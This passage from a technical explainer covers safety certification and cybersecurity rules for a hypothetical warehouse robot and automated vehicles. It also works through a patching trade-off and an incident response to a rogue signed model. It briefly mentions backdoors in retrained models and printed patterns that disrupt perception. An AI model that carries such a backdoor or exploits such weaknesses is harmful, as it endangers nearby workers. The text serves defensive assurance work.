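It also matters who assessed the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves before attaching the CE mark. It requires an outside body to do the assessment if a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The invented robot relies on its model to detect people at shelf height, but the model changes only when the manufacturer sends a new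 version. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so the manufacturer might conclude that no outside body has to assess the model.

Vehicle approvals can also depend on how the vehicle is used. The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and in 2026 it added separate technical specifications for automated valet parking.

### Three separate questions

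Whether a certificate is legally valid, whether the safety argument is still supported, and whether the machine is unsafe now are separate questions. For the invented robot, the answers could be:

| Situation | Certificate valid? | Argument supported? | Unsafe now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes a weakness that nobody has used yet | Usually | Not if it assumed there was no such weakness | Probably not |
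| Somebody has set the top speed to 2.0 m/s | For the design, but this robot no longer matches it | No | Yes, if a person walks towards it |
| The model fails attestation | For the design, but this robot no longer matches it | No | Unknown |
| The certificate expired last week and nothing else changed | No | Yes | No more than before |

A worker beside the robot may have to answer the last question within seconds, and should not wait for a lawyer or the assurance team before pressing the stop button. The legal answer can also depend on facts that have little to do with safety. In the Korean Tesla cases, for example, whether an owner was allowed to use a feature could depend on the country where the car was built.

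Under the machinery Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary. An example is an added protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must repeat the conformity assessment, unless they are a private user changing their own machine.

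Raising the hypothetical robot's speed to 2.0 m/s clearly increases the risk. But a lawyer could argue that the change is not substantial, because the company only needs to enlarge the scanner's zone, which means changing a setting rather than adding a device. However the change is classified, the robot would still need a 4.29 m zone and have only 3.2 m. Calling the change substantial would not help anyone either, because a literal reading would then make an intruder the robot's manufacturer.

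### Where the rules put deliberate attacks

The main rules differ in whether attacks belong in the safety argument or in a separate file:

| Rule | Date | Where attacks belong |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force since January 2021 | Separate files on cybersecurity and software updates |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published in 2021 | Separate threat analysis |
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period runs into 2027 | The duty to write a safety case leaves this open |
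| EU machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety risk assessment |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in 2025 | Safety requirements, as far as attacks affect robot safety |
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 | Hazard analysis first, then a separate security analysis |
| IEC 62443 | A series with parts of different dates | Separate security file |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Separate cybersecurity risk assessment |
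| EU AI Act | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Separate AI file, but machinery safety requirements for machines |

#### Vehicles

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and an approval for each vehicle type. Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to analyse threats and rate harm to people alongside financial, operational and privacy losses. An attack that affects braking could therefore appear in the cybersecurity file but not in the safety argument.

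Regulation 185, on automated driving, is the first of these rules to require a safety case. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). However, the vote did not bring it into force. The UN received the draft for notification on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notification to object (United Nations, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation also needs further steps, because each country has to implement it through its own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

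GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Manufacturers will need audited safety management over the system's whole life, according to UN News (2026). This approach suits learned driving software, which no fixed set of tests can cover. But it also relies more on the safety case's assumptions, and a carmaker can hardly argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk without assuming something about attackers.

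The older Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, handles attacks by requiring compliance with Regulation 155. If carmakers take the same approach under Regulation 185, the safety case should at least state which claims it takes from the cybersecurity file. That file gets some outside scrutiny. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approving authority should share cybersecurity information at least 14 days before a first approval, so that authorities elsewhere can comment, and again when it updates its assessment methods.

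#### Machinery and robots

The European Union is most explicit about attacks in its machinery Regulation. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The requirements bear on all four security conditions, though not equally:

- Unauthorised change: manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed and must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not. Its log of interventions and safety software versions has to cover five years after each upload.
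- Excess autonomy: a machine with self-evolving behaviour that works at varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Compromised command paths: connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither must a failure of wireless control.
- Manipulated perception: the Regulation does not name it, although the duty to withstand "external influences" could cover false laser pulses.

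All of these are safety requirements, so attacks belong in the same risk assessment as crushing and falling loads. A machine certified under an approved EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the requirements on corruption and control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. An assurance team should check whether the certificate covers the particular attack that must be prevented for its safety claim to hold. The packer who overfills totes doesn't fit the term "third parties" well, so the team should treat his actions as foreseeable misuse.

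The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, is specifically about protecting machinery against corruption. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft covers logging and collecting evidence, and refers to parts of IEC 62443. Following a draft creates no presumption of conformity with the Regulation, which would require a finished standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

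#### Industrial control, connected products and AI

IEC 61508 calls for the hazard analysis to consider reasonably foreseeable malicious or unauthorised acts. It then recommends a security threat analysis and refers engineers to IEC 62443. That series grades protection by the attacker it should withstand, from casual misuse at security level 1 to well-resourced specialists at level 4. These levels do not convert into safety integrity levels (SILs), so a controller with a SIL 3 certificate can still offer little resistance to someone with an engineering laptop.

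The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products sold in the EU, but not type-approved cars. It requires the product's technical file to include a cybersecurity risk assessment. A robot maker will therefore have to assess some attacks twice, once under this law and once under the Machinery Regulation, and different people may write the two assessments.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act so that most of it no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists attacks by third parties among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address, so the file that covers the invented robot's brakes should then also cover attacks on its model. Until then, the machinery Regulation protects software and data in general terms but has no specific rule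 on poisoned training data. AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, stays under the AI Act, and the high-risk rules apply to it from 2 December 2027.

### The patching conflict

A security fix changes a system that somebody has assessed, but waiting for a new assessment leaves a known weakness open. Suppose that the reassessment takes a certain time. If the company waits, each robot spends a share q of that time compromised, and hazardous events then occur at the rate c. If it installs the fix at once, there is a probability p that the fix itself is dangerous and causes hazardous events at the rate c′ until the reassessment reveals the problem. Installing it at once is safer if

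pc′ < qc.

The number of robots and the length of the wait affect both sides equally, so they drop out. Suppose publishing the weakness leads to one compromise per robot a year, and each lasts 12 hours because the company checks its robots once a day. Then q is 12/8,760, or 1 in 730. If a bad fix were as dangerous as a compromise, the company should install a fix immediately only if fewer than 1 in 730 such fixes are bad, which is a demanding standard for untested software. But if attackers were already taking over hundreds of robots, q would be far higher and almost any fix would be worth installing.

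The company can also reduce the risk while it tests. Disconnecting the affected link lowers q, and driving at 0.5 m/s with the arm folded lowers c. Trying the fix on 5 of 50 robots first limits the harm if the fix is faulty. These measures reduce output, so a warehouse operator should decide in advance how long it could tolerate them.

EU law can both speed up and delay security improvements. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to supply security updates separately from new features. This separation also helps assessors, because a fix with no new features is easier to check. However, the amended AI Act exempts many existing high-risk systems from its new requirements until their design changes significantly, so their operators have a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would improve security.

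#### Identifiers, impact analysis and agreed limits

Regulation 156 uses software identification numbers to link a vehicle's software to its approval. An assurance team can similarly record which tests support which software version. The number is weak evidence unless the team can also verify what software the machine is running, for instance by attestation.

Impact analysis identifies which claims a change could affect. If a fix alters only the Wi-Fi software on the invented robot's main computer, the team has to repeat the command-timing tests but not the braking tests. If it alters the scanner's controller, the team has to measure the reaction time again, because the zone allows only 0.042 s of extra delay. These conclusions depend on how well the parts are separated, since a fix to an operating system that both parts share could affect either.

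The team and its assessor can also agree on limits before the first approval. For the invented robot, a fix might go ahead without a new assessment if the reaction time stays below 0.24 s, the top speed stays at 1.5 m/s, and the model does not change. This is compatible with the machinery Regulation, because a change that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification. Automated testing can then quickly show whether a fix is within the limits. Van der Zwaan (2026), who works for Solid Sands, a tool vendor with an interest in selling such tests, argues that running them after each change can help maintain an existing safety case and identify deviations that need more analysis. The argument is sound for conventional software.

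#### Why retrained models are harder

Reassessing only the changed part of a system and keeping the rest of the evidence works poorly for a retrained model. Training can change every weight at once, so engineers cannot isolate a small altered part. They can tell from a new version number that the model is different, but not whether it now fails to detect, for example, people in orange jackets.

Agreed limits would have to describe behaviour instead. To show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical robot misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people at shelf height, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the manufacturer retrains the model every month, it needs that many new encounters each month. Reusing the old test images would take less work, but the developers may have tuned the model to them. A model that stays within such limits could also still contain a backdoor.

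Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance and they were part of the first assessment. The Commission does not have to carry this rule over into machinery law.

Sometimes the security fix is to retrain the model, for example when researchers find a printed pattern that disrupts it. The manufacturer could then run the new model without letting it control the robot, and compare its outputs with the old model's on the same scenes. Meanwhile, the robot should work with its arm folded, because the old model has a known weakness and nobody has assessed the new one.

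### Returning the invented robot to service

Suppose the warehouse has 50 of the invented robots, and each attests its software and model every eight hours. At 14:00, three robots report a model that is not on the assessed list. They had passed at 06:00. The update log shows that a technician's account installed the model at 06:40, but the technician is on holiday.

The team suspends every claim about the three robots that relies on tests of the model. It also suspends the claim that nobody can install an unapproved model on any of the 50 robots. The design's certificate is still valid, and nobody knows yet whether the altered model is dangerous.

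To contain the compromise, workers stop the three robots in an open aisle and disconnect the update service. They copy the robots' memory and logs before restarting anything, because a restart could erase the traces. The other 47 attest again after the disconnection and pass, so they keep working for now.

The log may be false, so the team assumes the altered model ran for the full eight hours on each robot, or 24 robot-hours. The safety target used earlier allows 50 robots to run compromised for a combined total of about 4.4 hours a year. If the altered model was as dangerous as the wrong speed setting, there was a 21% chance of at least one hazardous event, so the team should ask the morning shift about near misses.

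Next, the team restores the assessed version from an offline copy. Technicians install it by cable and check the firmware, settings, calibration and model against those listed in the assessment. The old test results then apply again, but the old weaknesses also return, because this is the same version the intruder broke into.

The technician's reused password seems to explain the break-in, but the robots accept only signed models, and a password cannot produce a signature by itself. The investigators find that the signing key was stored on the fleet server, so the intruder could have signed anything and may also have controlled the server. The suspension now has to cover the claim that commands are genuine, and the other 47 robots have to stop too. If the team had ended the investigation after changing the password, the intruder could have returned with a copy of the key.

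The company rebuilds the server, moves the signing key to a separate device and gives every robot a new key. The model and braking tests still count in the reassessment because those parts are identical to the assessed ones. The team needs new evidence that the robots reject anything signed with the old key and that stop orders still arrive in time. It also has to shorten the eight-hour interval between attestations, which far exceeds the 53-minute dwell-time budget.

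Someone with no responsibility for the warehouse's output then approves the return of five robots, and the rest return after a week without unexplained signs. If the investigators had not found out how the model got its signature, the robots could have returned only under restrictions that did not depend on knowing this, such as loading by hand with the arm folded.

The company must also tell the manufacturer, whose legal deadlines may start before the investigation is over. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not conform must take corrective action immediately, and inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk. If the manufacturer designed the fleet server to store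 the signing key, every other customer has the same weakness, and the certificate for the design is in doubt.
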